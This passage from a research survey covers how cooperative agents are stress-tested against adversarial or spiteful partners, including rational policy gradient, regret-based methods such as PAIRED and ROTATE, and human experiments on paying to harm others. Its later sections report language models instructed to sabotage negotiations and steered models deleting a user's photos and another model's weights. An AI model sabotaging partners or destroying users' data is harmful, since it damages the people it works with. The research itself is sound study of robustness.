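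One example is a small cooperative game in which the victim chooses A or B. One of the adversary's actions, E, gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. An unconstrained adversary always plays E, so the victim has nothing to learn. The constraint allows only actions that are a best response to some victim strategy, which rules out E. If the victim always plays A, the constrained adversary plays D, the best response to B, and the victim can improve by playing B more often. In equilibrium the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it 0.5 against every rational partner.

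The constraint also fixes the earlier coordination game in which every policy scored −1 because the partner could play Ruin. Ruin is never a best response, so the constraint excludes it, and an agent that plays Left one time in three again scores 2/3.

### Which harm counts as rational

In a two-player game with finitely many actions, a policy is a best response to some policy of the other player exactly when no alternative, pure or mixed, earns more against every policy the other player could choose. A tester with the full payoff table can therefore find the rational replies by discarding every policy that always earns less than some alternative.

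In the running example, this removes Wreck and leaves Share and Take. Open then scores 2 and Guarded scores 3. No mixture beats Guarded, because a hostile partner can choose Take against any mixture that sometimes leaves the store open. If the agent plays Open 45 percent of the time, an exploiter shares, but a hostile partner can give up 0.1 of its own payoff to take, which lowers the agent's payoff from 3.45 to 2.55. The constraint allows Take here because it is the best response to a store that is always open.

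The constraint doesn't limit how much the partner gives up. Lauffer and colleagues tried a version of Chicken in which each player either yields or insists. Both get 0 if they both yield, and both lose 10 if they both insist. If only one yields, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1. Insisting is the best response to a player that yields, so the constraint allows an adversarial partner to insist even against a victim that also insists, where it loses 10 instead of the 1 it would lose by yielding. In their experiments the adversary always insisted, with or without the constraint, and the victim learned to yield.

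But the constraint can exclude harmful replies that barely reduce the partner's own payoff. Suppose Litter, the extra reply that always gives the agent 1 less than Share, gives the partner the same payoff as sharing. It is then a best response to Guarded, so the test includes it. Lowering the partner's payoff from littering by just 0.01 means it is never a best response, so the test excludes it. A harm budget treats the two cases almost alike, which seems closer to how a real partner would behave.

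In zero-sum games the constraint changes nothing, because the reply that minimises the victim's payoff is already a best response to the victim.

### How to train a rational adversary

In a large game, nobody can list the rational policies. Lauffer and colleagues' method, rational policy gradient (RPG), avoids the need for a list by training a third player, the manipulator. The manipulator takes the victim's place in practice games against the adversary, which learns only to increase its own payoff. The manipulator's task is to teach the adversary habits that will hurt the real victim.

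Each round of training has four steps:

1. Copy the adversary, and let the copy take one or more learning steps against the manipulator, each aimed at raising the copy's own payoff.
2. Let the updated copy play against the victim and record the victim's payoff.
3. Calculate how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have changed what the copy learned, and so the victim's payoff. Adjust the manipulator in the direction that lowers that payoff.
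4. Let the real adversary take an ordinary learning step against the manipulator.

Write θ for the adversary's parameters, φ for the manipulator's, and α and β for the sizes of their learning steps. With a single practice step, the first three steps are

θ′ = θ + α ∇θ u₂(θ, φ)

φ ← φ − β ∇φ u₁(victim, θ′).

The manipulator affects the victim only through θ′, which depends on φ because the copy practised against the manipulator. Influencing another player through its learning is called opponent shaping. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

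In the small cooperative game, a manipulator facing a victim that always plays A would learn to play B. The adversary would then learn to play D, because D earns the highest reward against B, and nothing would ever reward the adversary for playing E.

An adversary that has trained only with the manipulator may play badly against the victim because the victim is unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a small amount of training with the victim, in which the adversary again tries to increase its own payoff. They give this training a weight of 0.1 to 0.15 in their larger games. Too much of it removes the manipulator's influence.

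The method comes without a proof that it converges to rational policies. It needs large batches of games because estimates of the manipulator's influence are noisy. One version ran about three times slower than the same algorithm without manipulators.

### Attacks in a coin game and a kitchen

The main test of these attacks was a game where two players walk around a grid collecting red and green coins. When they meet and interact, the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection, and both players score 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. Lauffer and colleagues hid the players' positions from each other so that neither could react to the other's movements.

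Victims trained by several methods each faced three attacks. The unconstrained attack minimises the victim's score. The rational attack does the same but rules out partners that sabotage themselves. The regret attack, under the same constraint, searches for a partner with which the victim does badly but another trained agent does well. The table gives the victims' average scores.

| How the victim was trained | Unconstrained attack | Rational attack | Regret attack |
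|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

In self-play, a policy trains with copies of itself. PAIRED trains a victim against partners chosen to maximise its regret, and adversarial diversity trains a set of policies, each to do well with copies of itself and badly with the others.

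The unconstrained attack reduced every victim's score to 0.0 by collecting no coins, so the scores did not distinguish a good victim from a useless one. Adversarial training without the constraint produced a victim that scored 0.0 against everything, because its training partner had never given it a chance to score.

The self-play victim's score of 0.96 under the rational attack overstates its robustness. The regret attack obeys the same constraint and reduced that victim's score to 0.16, so the rational attack missed a much more damaging rational partner. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the rational attack finds weaknesses inconsistently. The PAIRED-RPG victim scored about the same under both attacks, which is better evidence of robustness than a high score under one.

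They also tested the rational attack in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. A policy trained by self-play in a small kitchen scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the constrained adversary. The victim had learned to walk around its partner clockwise, but the adversary walked counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to move out of the way. Walking counterclockwise is sensible with a partner that does the same, so the attack exposed a weakness that an ordinary newcomer might also expose.

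In the same kitchen, adversarial diversity produced pairs of policies that each scored 240 when paired with themselves but 1.25 when paired with each other. One cook was standing in front of the plate dispenser to block the other, although the policies looked like incompatible ways to cook. With the constraint, the policies scored 240 both with themselves and with each other.

### What these tests leave open

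The coin game, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, which Lauffer and colleagues also used, all give both players the same reward. In such a game, an exploiter maximises the agent's payoff along with its own, so a best-response test can never show harm. An unconstrained worst-case partner minimises both payoffs, so that test counts self-sabotage as harm. The constraint against self-sabotage is therefore especially useful here, but the results provide little evidence about games with mixed motives, where a partner can gain by hurting the agent.

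For mixed motives, Lauffer and colleagues offer only small matrix games. Besides Chicken, they used this one, with the victim's payoff first:

| Victim's action | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

The adversary played E without the constraint, but with it, training converged to an even mix of C and D, the two rational actions. This mix gives the victim an average of 1.5 whatever the victim does, and it is a best response to a victim that plays A half the time.

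Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) study larger games with mixed motives in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but they seek robustness to careless players, not hostile ones. Their players make quantal-response errors and dislike risk. The resulting policies were substantially more robust with unfamiliar partners than policies based on Nash equilibrium.

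### Counting only avoidable losses

Regret offers another way to discount sabotage. When both policies are fixed, the agent's regret is

max u₁(π′, σ) − u₁(π, σ), where the maximum runs over the agent's policies π′.

If a partner ruins the outcome whatever the agent does, every policy has zero regret against that partner. The tester can therefore ignore Ruin when looking for the policy with the lowest maximum regret in the coordination game with Ruin. That policy is to play Left two-thirds of the time, because missing a payoff of 2 causes more regret than missing a payoff of 1.

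The running example gives these regrets:

| Partner's reply | Agent's best possible payoff | Regret of Open | Regret of Guarded | Regret of an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wreck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximum regret | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Open and Guarded have the same maximum regret, and mixing them evenly halves it. Any other mixture has a higher maximum regret, because an agent that plays Open with probability p has a regret of p against Take and 1 − p against the other two replies.

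Deleting the Wreck row would not change the maximum regrets, although Wreck completely changed the maximin policy. When the partner plays Wreck, regret still counts the 1 that Guarded loses compared with Open, because the agent could have avoided that loss. A tester can also compute regret without knowing the partner's payoffs, which are needed to decide which replies are rational.

The way a tester chooses difficult cases can change which situations get tested. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) compares two ways of choosing them in a team game with three possible flags. An adversary that minimised the team's payoff favoured a flag with a low payoff and little regret, which is the gap between what the team achieved and what it could have achieved. An adversary that maximised regret favoured a flag with a higher payoff but a larger gap.

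Regret also has a weakness, because a policy's score depends on which other policies are available to the agent. Suppose the store owner could also install sprinklers, which would give the agent 4 against Wreck and 0 against the other replies. The maximum regret of Open would rise to 3 and that of the even mix to 3.5, so Open would now score better than the even mix, even though neither policy's payoffs had changed.

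*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) measures regret in the partner's payoffs and calls it altruistic regret. This is how far the partner falls short of what it would receive in an efficient equilibrium, so it measures how well the agent serves its partner rather than how well the agent protects itself.

### Partners trained to maximise regret

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020, originally to design environments, such as mazes, for training a single agent. A designer program looks for an environment in which the agent in training does badly but a second agent does well. Neither agent can solve an impossible maze, so the designer gets no reward for building one, which pushes it toward mazes that are hard but solvable.

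The method can fail when the designer controls a partner instead of a maze, because a partner can behave differently with different agents. The partner can cooperate with an agent that completes a secret handshake and sabotage all others, which produces high regret without teaching the agent being trained anything about cooperation.

Sabotage can be attractive even without a handshake. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, give this example, in which both players receive the payoff shown:

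| Agent's action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

Against X, the agent gets 5 whatever it does, so its regret is 0. If the agent plays A with probability p, its regret against Y is 1 − p. A partner that maximises the agent's regret therefore plays Y, giving up at least 4 of its own payoff to expose a mistake that lowers the agent's payoff by at most 1. Lauffer and colleagues' constraint would exclude Y, because X always gives the partner a higher payoff.

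Wang and colleagues instead reward the partner for being competent, meaning able to do well with a suitable teammate. The partner maximises

regret + λ × (the team's score when the partner plays with its best response),

where λ is now the weight on competence and not the spite weight. In the example, X earns the partner 5λ and Y earns it 1 − p + λ, so the partner prefers X once λ exceeds (1 − p)/4. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that the partner's score with its best response is at least

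(λRmax + Rmin)/(λ + 1),

where Rmax is the highest score that any partner can reach with its best response, and Rmin is the lowest score that any partner can cause with the agent. Increasing λ raises this floor towards Rmax.

The floor applies only to whole games played from the start, so a partner can still sabotage the game in situations that its ideal teammate never reaches. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its ideal teammate keeps away, so the robot never stops and passes the test of competence. If another teammate comes too close, the robot blocks the kitchen and the teammate cannot clear it.

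The rationality constraint has the same gap in games with several moves. Suppose the partner in the running example can see whether the store has a guard before acting, and its policy is to take from an open store and burn down a guarded one. This policy is a best response to an owner who never posts a guard, because the partner then never burns the store, so the constraint still allows Wreck.

ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues, closes this gap by starting some practice games from situations the partner has reached with the agent. At a random moment, the partner's best response takes the agent's place, and the partner earns a reward based on how well the new team does from there. A partner that had blocked the kitchen would lose that reward. The agent then trains with every partner generated so far, so it does not forget how to deal with earlier ones.

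Unlike Lauffer and colleagues' constraint, this requirement allows a partner that is competent but not ideal for anyone, and it excludes one that is ideal for somebody but sabotages the game in situations that person never reaches.

Wang and colleagues used a five-round game with three actions to test whether the requirement prevents sabotage. Each player scores 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, both lose 1 and the game ends. Partners trained on whole-game regret alone were almost certain to choose S in more than a third of the 341 situations that can arise before the game ends. Partners trained with ROTATE almost never chose S.

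### Restricting the adversary to familiar behaviour

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) prevent sabotage by limiting which partners the adversary can produce. They first train a generative model to imitate simulated agents that cooperate with one another. The model turns a list of numbers into a partner, and similar lists give similar partners. They then freeze the model and train an adversary to choose the numbers that cause the most regret. Because the adversary cannot change the model, it cannot give a partner new behaviors such as secret handshakes.

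They measure regret as the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. This can understate the agent's regret, because a copy of the partner may not be its best teammate.

The frozen model was not enough by itself. When Chaudhary and colleagues told the adversary to minimise the team's score, it kept choosing the same kind of partner, such as one that stood still in a corner. A partner that stands still also fails when paired with a copy of itself, so it causes little regret. When the adversary was told to maximise regret instead, it chose many kinds of partner, and the agent trained with them performed better.

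Forty people then played Overcooked with agents trained by this method and by five others. In the more complicated of two kitchens, the new agent scored 38 percent more than the previous best. In the other kitchen, the two did not differ significantly. The people were trying to cooperate, and the model had learned only from cooperative agents, so these results do not show how the agent would do with a hostile partner.

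### Does regret choose better training partners?

In their own comparison, Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE on a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, each with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the other, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, the best method trained the agent against partners that minimised its score. This worst-case method came last in the foraging game and in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone. Worst-case training therefore worked only when the agent could manage without its partner.

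Later evidence for regret is less clear. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared methods under equal computing budgets, trying up to 140 settings for each method on each task. The library comes from the University of Texas at Austin, where several of ROTATE's developers also work. No method was best on all five tasks. ROTATE was among the three strongest overall, along with CoMeDi, which trains partners to differ from one another, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains ordinary cooperative agents from different random starts and keeps some of their earlier versions. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) found that two methods did better with a simulated human in all five test kitchens when they chose training situations by the team's score instead of by regret.

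Regret is also hard to estimate, because the tester must know how well the best possible agent would have done. *JaxAHT* usually estimated this by training a new agent with each partner, but some agents trained with many partners did better than the estimated best. If a partner is hard to learn to play with, the new agent may do badly too, and the tester will mistake an avoidable loss for an unavoidable one. Wang and colleagues checked their own estimates for ROTATE and found errors but no consistent bias.

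Even an accurate estimate covers only the partners in the test. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) studies both worst-case payoff and maximum regret over a chosen set of situations with different partners. It proves that a policy with the best worst-case payoff on the training set nearly keeps that guarantee in new situations that are close enough to those in the set. A saboteur unlike the training partners could still do more damage.

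### The partner that the test leaves out

Excluding irrational partners makes the test more informative but leaves the agent unprotected if it meets one. In the running example, the rationality constraint removes Wreck, which makes Guarded the recommended choice, with a score of 3. If the partner burns the store down anyway, the agent gets 0, when Open would have given it 1. Minimising maximum regret does not solve the problem either, because the even mix averages 0.5 against Wreck, below the security value of 1.

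One can reply that a training signal and a guarantee serve different purposes. A training partner should expose mistakes that the agent can correct. In the coin game, an unconstrained saboteur failed to do this, and the victim trained against it learned nothing, scoring 0.0 even with partners willing to cooperate. A guarantee, however, has to cover every partner that might appear, including those from which the agent can learn nothing.

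This reply justifies leaving out Ruin, which does the same damage whatever the agent does. It is a weaker reason to leave out Wreck, because an agent that learned to leave the store open would lose 1 less. Whether that lesson justifies including Wreck in training depends on how often partners harm others at their own expense.

A designer can still train the agent with rational partners and then calculate or estimate its worst-case payoff separately. Guarded earns 3 with a rational partner and 0 in the worst case, while Open earns 2 and 1. A designer who chooses Guarded for its payoff of 3 then knows that the store has no protection against arson.

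## Do partners harm others at their own cost?

Whether to guard the store or leave it open depends on how many partners would burn it down at a loss to themselves. They may do so out of spite, out of envy of someone better off, to hurt someone who has hurt them or soon will, or because they misunderstand the game. These motives matter to a tester because they lead partners to harm different agents. A spiteful partner harms even a poor or harmless agent, while an envious partner leaves the poor one alone and a vengeful partner leaves the harmless one alone.

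### When natural selection favours spite

In biology, an act is spiteful if it reduces the reproduction of both the actor and the victim. W. D. Hamilton argued in 1970 that selection can favour such acts when the victim is less closely related to the actor than an average member of the population is. More of the next generation then comes from animals that share the actor's genes.

Let c be the actor's cost, h the victim's loss and r their relatedness, measured so that the population average, counting the actor itself, is zero. Selection favours the act if

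−r h > c.

The actor will therefore pay up to −r units for each unit of harm, so −r is its spite weight. In a population of N animals with no close relatives, the actor's relatedness to itself is 1 and its relatedness to each of the others is r. Since these must average zero, 1 + (N − 1)r = 0, and the spite weight is

λ = 1/(N − 1).

The economist Mark Schaffer reached a similar result in 1988 without using genes. If successful policies spread, a policy only has to earn more than the others, even if it earns less than it could. Suppose one player gives up c of its own payoff to lower one rival's payoff by h. The average payoff of its N − 1 rivals falls by h/(N − 1), so the player gets ahead of that average if h/(N − 1) is more than c. The spite weight, 1/(N − 1), is 1 with two players, 1/9 with ten and 1/99 with a hundred, so spite gives an advantage mainly in small populations. But harm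 that hits every rival at once, as with the cryptocurrency miners described earlier, lowers the average by the full h in a population of any size.

Selection of this kind produces a spite weight above 2/3, the level at which a partner wrecks a guarded store, only when N is 2. It also matters who competes with whom. If visitors to stores compete with other visitors and not with store owners, selection favours harming those other visitors rather than the agent, because burning down a store gives a visitor no advantage over its rivals unless they needed that store too.

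Spite also seems to be rare among animals. Victims fight back, most potential victims are about as closely related to the actor as the average member of the population, and the least related animals often live too far away to harm. Some acts that look spiteful benefit the actor, as when a male lion kills another male's cubs, which brings their mother back into heat so that he can mate with her. A better example of spite is the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*. Some of its larvae develop early into soldiers, which never reproduce and attack less related larvae in the same host.

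### Paying to burn other people's money

The most direct way to measure a spite weight in people is to let them pay a fixed price to reduce someone else's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) did this in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* with 116 participants in groups of four. The participants first made money by betting. Two members of each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, could bet more in each round and received a large gift, and everyone in the group knew this. Each participant could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money. Depending on the session, burning one unit cost participants 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units of their own.

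In the main sessions, 62.5 percent of participants burned money, and participants lost an average of 48.7 percent of their earnings. The price of burning had no detectable effect on the share who burned, but the average amount burned fell from about 940 units at prices up to 0.1 to about 525 units at the highest price, 0.25. Participants who faced the highest price spent an average of 14.6 percent of their own earnings on burning. Someone who pays 0.25 to destroy one unit, and has no other motive, has a spite weight of at least 0.25.

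Confusion explains little of the burning. Zizzo and Oswald removed participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they had misunderstood, and 62.3 percent of the rest still burned. In about half of the sessions, an experimenter also explained aloud that burning could not earn anyone money. Among participants who understood, 58 percent burned after this explanation, compared with 67 percent without it. Another possible flaw is that the experimenters reset negative balances to zero, which made burning free for anyone who expected to be ruined. But about as many non-burners as burners ended up ruined.

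Envy and resentment explain much more. Participants burned the money of the rich more than that of the poor. Disadvantaged participants especially targeted money that others had received as gifts, burning about one extra unit for each extra unit of gift money. Advantaged participants did not single out gifts, and Zizzo and Oswald suspect that many of them were retaliating in advance. One wrote "So I fried them first" after explaining that they expected the others to attack them.

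A later experiment, *Fear the evil eye*, removed the reason to retaliate. All participants chose how much of the others' earnings to burn, but only one randomly selected person's choices took effect, so that person could not lose money to the others. Almost half still burned, and they destroyed about 23 percent of the others' earnings. Up to a price of about 0.22, participants spent more on burning as it became more expensive, because the amount they burned fell by a smaller proportion than the price rose. Three-quarters of those who burned did so to richer participants at least as much as to poorer ones, which suggests that envy or a wish for equality was still a motive.

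These experiments show that many people will pay to harm others, but not that they have a fixed spite weight. How much they will pay depends on whether the victim has more than they do and whether they think the victim deserves to. An agent should therefore expect more of this harm if it visibly earns more than its partner through luck or privilege.

### Harm without envy

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed the joy-of-destruction game to remove envy as a motive. They had 40 students in the Netherlands earn money by evaluating magazine advertisements. In each round, each student received between one and three advertisements at random, so both members of a pair could expect the same income. Each could then destroy up to 80 cents of the other's income without paying or gaining anything.

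In the open condition, victims could see exactly how much their partners had destroyed. In the hidden condition, each student also lost up to €1.60 of income at random, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open condition and 39.4 percent in the hidden one.

Students with low incomes did not destroy noticeably more than those with high incomes, which suggests they were not trying to catch up. In the hidden condition, how much students destroyed did not depend on how much they had lost in the previous round, which counts against ordinary retaliation. They may still have expected an attack and retaliated in advance. The sample was small, and the same pairs played together throughout.

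Because destruction was free, any positive spite weight would be enough to explain it. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how an indifferent partner breaks ties. In the hidden condition, about four decisions in ten went against the other player, contrary to the usual assumption that an indifferent partner breaks ties in the agent's favour. A tester should be especially cautious about ties when the agent cannot tell who harmed it.

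In a later version by Abbink and Herrmann, participants played a single round and paid one unit for every five they destroyed, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a survey of these experiments (Jeon and Mago, 2026). When participants could hide what they had done, 25.8 percent destroyed money, compared with 10 percent when they couldn't. Most of them had another motive, since 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money in the hidden condition and 85.7 percent in the open one expected the other player to do the same. So about 11 percent of all participants in the hidden condition, and between 1 and 2 percent in the open one, paid to harm someone they did not expect to harm them.

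### Removing the fear of attack

Asking people what they expect is an imperfect way to identify fear, since a spiteful person may assume that others are spiteful too. A cleaner test is to give only one player the power to destroy, which almost eliminated destruction in two experiments that Jeon and Mago describe. In one, a repeated game, a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and leave the other unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could strike and zero when only one could. In a simpler, single-round version, about half of players struck when both could, but only 4 percent did when the other player couldn't.

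Harm was more common in other one-sided games. Kessler and colleagues reported a rate of harm of 15.5 percent. Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago ran an online experiment with over 400 Americans. About 11 percent destroyed a stranger's money when it cost them nothing and they knew nothing about the stranger's income or politics. More did so when they learned that the stranger was richer or supported the other party. So when people have no reason for fear or envy, between none and about one in six do harm.

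Circumstances can change these rates considerably. In a study of Namibian herders by Prediger and colleagues, 40 percent of participants from areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's income, compared with 23.3 percent from better areas. Among those who expected no attack, the rates were still 22 and 7 percent, respectively. Bauer and colleagues, whose samples totalled more than 10,000 people, found that destruction rose from roughly 4 to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. In a study by Müller and colleagues, destruction fell to almost zero when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property. Giving participants something else to do also reduced destruction, which suggests that some people destroy money because they are bored.

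Jeon and Mago report that the meta-analysis *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) found that people destroy money about 30 percent of the time when they can, and that they destroy about 20 percent of the maximum amount. In many of the experiments behind such figures, people could act out of envy or fear, so 30 percent is too high an estimate of how many people are spiteful towards a harmless stranger. *Antisocial behavior in experiments* (Sanjaya, 2023) reviewed 46 studies and identified a wish to reduce inequality and pure spite as main motives.

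### Punishing the generous

In a public goods experiment, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. The members can then pay to fine one another. The fines often fall on people who contributed little, as most researchers expected. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports this experiment in 16 participant pools around the world. People in some pools fined high contributors as much as low ones, and in some the fines on high contributors were severe enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment usually brings.

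The differences between cities were large. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where students quickly learned to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many paid to punish people more generous than themselves, even though they benefited from that generosity.

Envy of income is unlikely to explain why people fine high contributors, because high contributors end the contribution stage with less money than the others. Revenge is harder to rule out. When the game lasts several rounds, a person who was fined for contributing little may suspect that the generous members were responsible and fine them in return. The punisher may also use the fine to discourage high contributions that make others look bad.

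Students in Boston and Athens behaved very differently under comparable rules, so a tester who measures how many partners do costly harm in one population may have a poor guide to the number in another.

### Bidding up a rival's price

Auctions let people harm others without giving them an explicit option to do so. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who cares only about its own profit does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. A spiteful bidder may bid more, because a losing bid can set the price the winner pays.

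Suppose the item is worth $50 to the partner and either $60 or $80 to the agent, with equal probability, and the agent bids its true value. If the partner bids $59 instead of $50, it costs the agent $9 at no risk to itself. If it bids $79, it costs the agent $29 when the item is worth $80 to the agent. But when the item is worth $60 to the agent, the partner wins and pays $60, which costs each of them $10. On average, bidding $79 instead of $59 costs the agent another $10.50 and the partner $5, so the partner prefers the higher bid only if its spite weight is above about 0.48.

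The same reasoning gives a formula for estimating spite weights from bids. Suppose two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both bidders have spite weight λ. In equilibrium, a bidder who values the item at v bids

b(v) = v + λ(1 − v)/(1 + 2λ).

With λ = 0.25, a bidder who values the item at 0.5 bids about 0.58. Raising the bid is worthwhile until the risk of winning at a loss offsets the extra harm from making the rival pay more when the rival wins.

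Bidders may bid above value because they misunderstand the rules or enjoy winning, rather than out of spite. If spite is the cause, the formula predicts that overbidding shrinks as v rises and disappears at v = 1, because bidders with low values are more likely to lose and so to set the rival's price. An experimenter could also test for spite by replacing the rival with a computer whose profits nobody receives. This should stop spiteful bidders from overbidding, but not confused ones.

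### Language models told to do harm

Computer programs complicate the question further, because someone may have instructed them to do harm. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six copies of the language model GPT-4 negotiate over a building project. The copies played parties such as the company leading the project, the ministry funding it and an environmental group. Each party had secret scores for the possible terms and a minimum score it would accept. A deal normally needed the consent of five parties, including the company and the ministry.

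The researchers told most of the agents to compromise. In some games, they told one or two to be greedy, meaning to get the highest score possible while still reaching a deal. In others, they told one to sabotage the negotiation by isolating another party, which either the researchers or the agent chose.

| Instructions | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
| One party seeking limits on the project is greedy | 57% |
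| The project's leader is greedy | 27% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| A saboteur chooses its own target | 63% |
| A saboteur has a named target | 58% |

With about 20 negotiations per condition, the differences among the four results between 57 and 65 percent are too small to mean much. The greedy leader clearly differed, preventing far more deals than either saboteur. This also hurt its own score, because the rules gave a greedy agent only its minimum score if the negotiation failed. Greed combined with poor judgement can therefore look like spite to a tester who sees only that both sides lost. However, the leader was in a better position to block a deal than the saboteur, so this doesn't show that greed is generally more destructive.

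The saboteur gained by harming the others, because the researchers gave it a higher score for a failed negotiation than for any deal. This made it partly an exploiter whose interests conflicted with everyone else's. The researchers also told it to minimise the target's score, so its hostility towards that party came from the prompt. GPT-3.5, an older model, did not act consistently with its instructions in the same role. The experiment shows that one of the better models of its time could carry out sabotage, but not how often a model would choose it without being told to.

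For an agent that deals with the public, users' instructions may still be the main reason partners harm it at a loss to themselves. Anyone who wants to hurt the agent can tell a program to do so and decide how much the program may give up. The program's spite weight then depends on its user, so experiments on the program alone cannot set an upper limit on that weight.

### Harm that training rewards

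Training can also unintentionally produce programs that give up some of their own score to lower an opponent's. If developers reward a program for its score minus its opponent's, its spite weight is 1. If they reward it for its score minus the average score of its N − 1 rivals, its weight towards each rival is 1/(N − 1), as in Schaffer's argument. Ranking programs in a tournament and keeping only the best can have a similar effect, especially when few programs compete.

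A program trained to finish ahead may keep this habit of harming others when only its own score counts, or it may adapt. Results from zero-sum games cannot show which. A test would need to train matched programs, some on their own scores and others on relative scores, then give all of them the same opportunity to harm another player at the loss of some of their own score.

### Harm that nobody asked for

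There is no good evidence yet on how often language models harm others at a loss to themselves when they are neither instructed nor rewarded to do so. Several recent experiments let models give up some of their own payoff to hurt another player, but most also give them a grievance.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner, the same 0.2 ratio as in Abbink and Herrmann's study. But the model chose after giving its partner 50 points and learning that the partner had given nothing back, so any harm would be retaliation.

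*Outraged AI* (2025) tested models as bystanders. A model watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. If the divider keeps 25 points, the model gives up at most 0.36 points (9/25) for each point it destroys. If the divider keeps 15, the maximum is 0.6. The experiment was about punishing unfairness, so a high rate of punishment after an unequal split would not be evidence of spite. Giving up points to punish an equal split would be better evidence, because no one would have harmed the model or divided the points unfairly.

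The closest example so far comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which had language models play a public goods game in which they could pay to fine each other. Some models fined the highest contributors from the first round, when they had no earlier play to retaliate for, though one with 32 billion parameters fined low contributors instead. The models that fined generous players chose the most conspicuous contributor regardless of what had happened before. This looks more like a mistaken reflex than a wish to do harm, since a spiteful player would have no particular reason to choose the most generous victim.

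*The Pain Axis* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. Without interference, models never chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights when they could do nothing instead. Deletion carried no stated penalty, so even a slightly spiteful model should have chosen it. In another test, models chose to help the user 65 percent of the time, even though helping meant losing some of their own access to tools.

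The researchers then altered the models' internal activity along a direction that they associate with pain. The models then deleted the photos more often, 75 percent of the time, and the other model's weights 58 percent of the time, also an increase. A random alteration raised the rates to 13 and 21 percent, so part of the increase may come from disrupting the model. The results without any alteration are consistent with a spite weight of zero, but the choices were simple and the destructive option was obvious. A model might behave differently in a long competition where the harm is less obvious.

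People may also pay to harm those who use language models. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), Jeon and Mago gave participants 40 pence that they could spend on reducing the bonuses of workers who had completed tasks with a model's help, and report that participants were willing to do so. The researchers designed the experiment to test resentment of undeserved earnings, so it doesn't measure pure spite. But an artificial agent that earns money for its owner might provoke similar resentment.

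### What range of spite weights is plausible?

As before, Guarded is better than Open if fewer than one-third of partners have a spite weight above 2/3 and none has a weight above 5. Few experiments have made destruction that expensive for the destroyer. Jeon and Mago note that the destroyer nearly always loses less than the victim.

Anyone who would pay 2/3 of a unit to destroy one unit should also destroy it for free, so the share of people who do harm for free still sets an upper limit on the share who would pay to do it. In the one-sided game with anonymous Americans, that limit was about 11 percent. If the agent's partners are like those participants and have no reason to fear or envy it, the designer should post the guard.

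The ceiling is less helpful when partners can hide, or when they are afraid or envious. In Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden condition, people destroyed money in 39.4 percent of decisions, and 62.5 percent of Zizzo and Oswald's participants paid to burn it. Both figures are above one-third, so arsonists could be common enough to make Open the better policy. However, so many people are unlikely to pay a price of 2/3. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, a straight line through the amounts burned at prices of 0.1 and 0.25 would reach zero at about 0.44, although two points are a weak basis for a forecast. Participants who faced the highest price gave up 14.6 percent of their earnings on average, whereas wrecking a guarded store would cost the partner two-thirds of what it could have earned.

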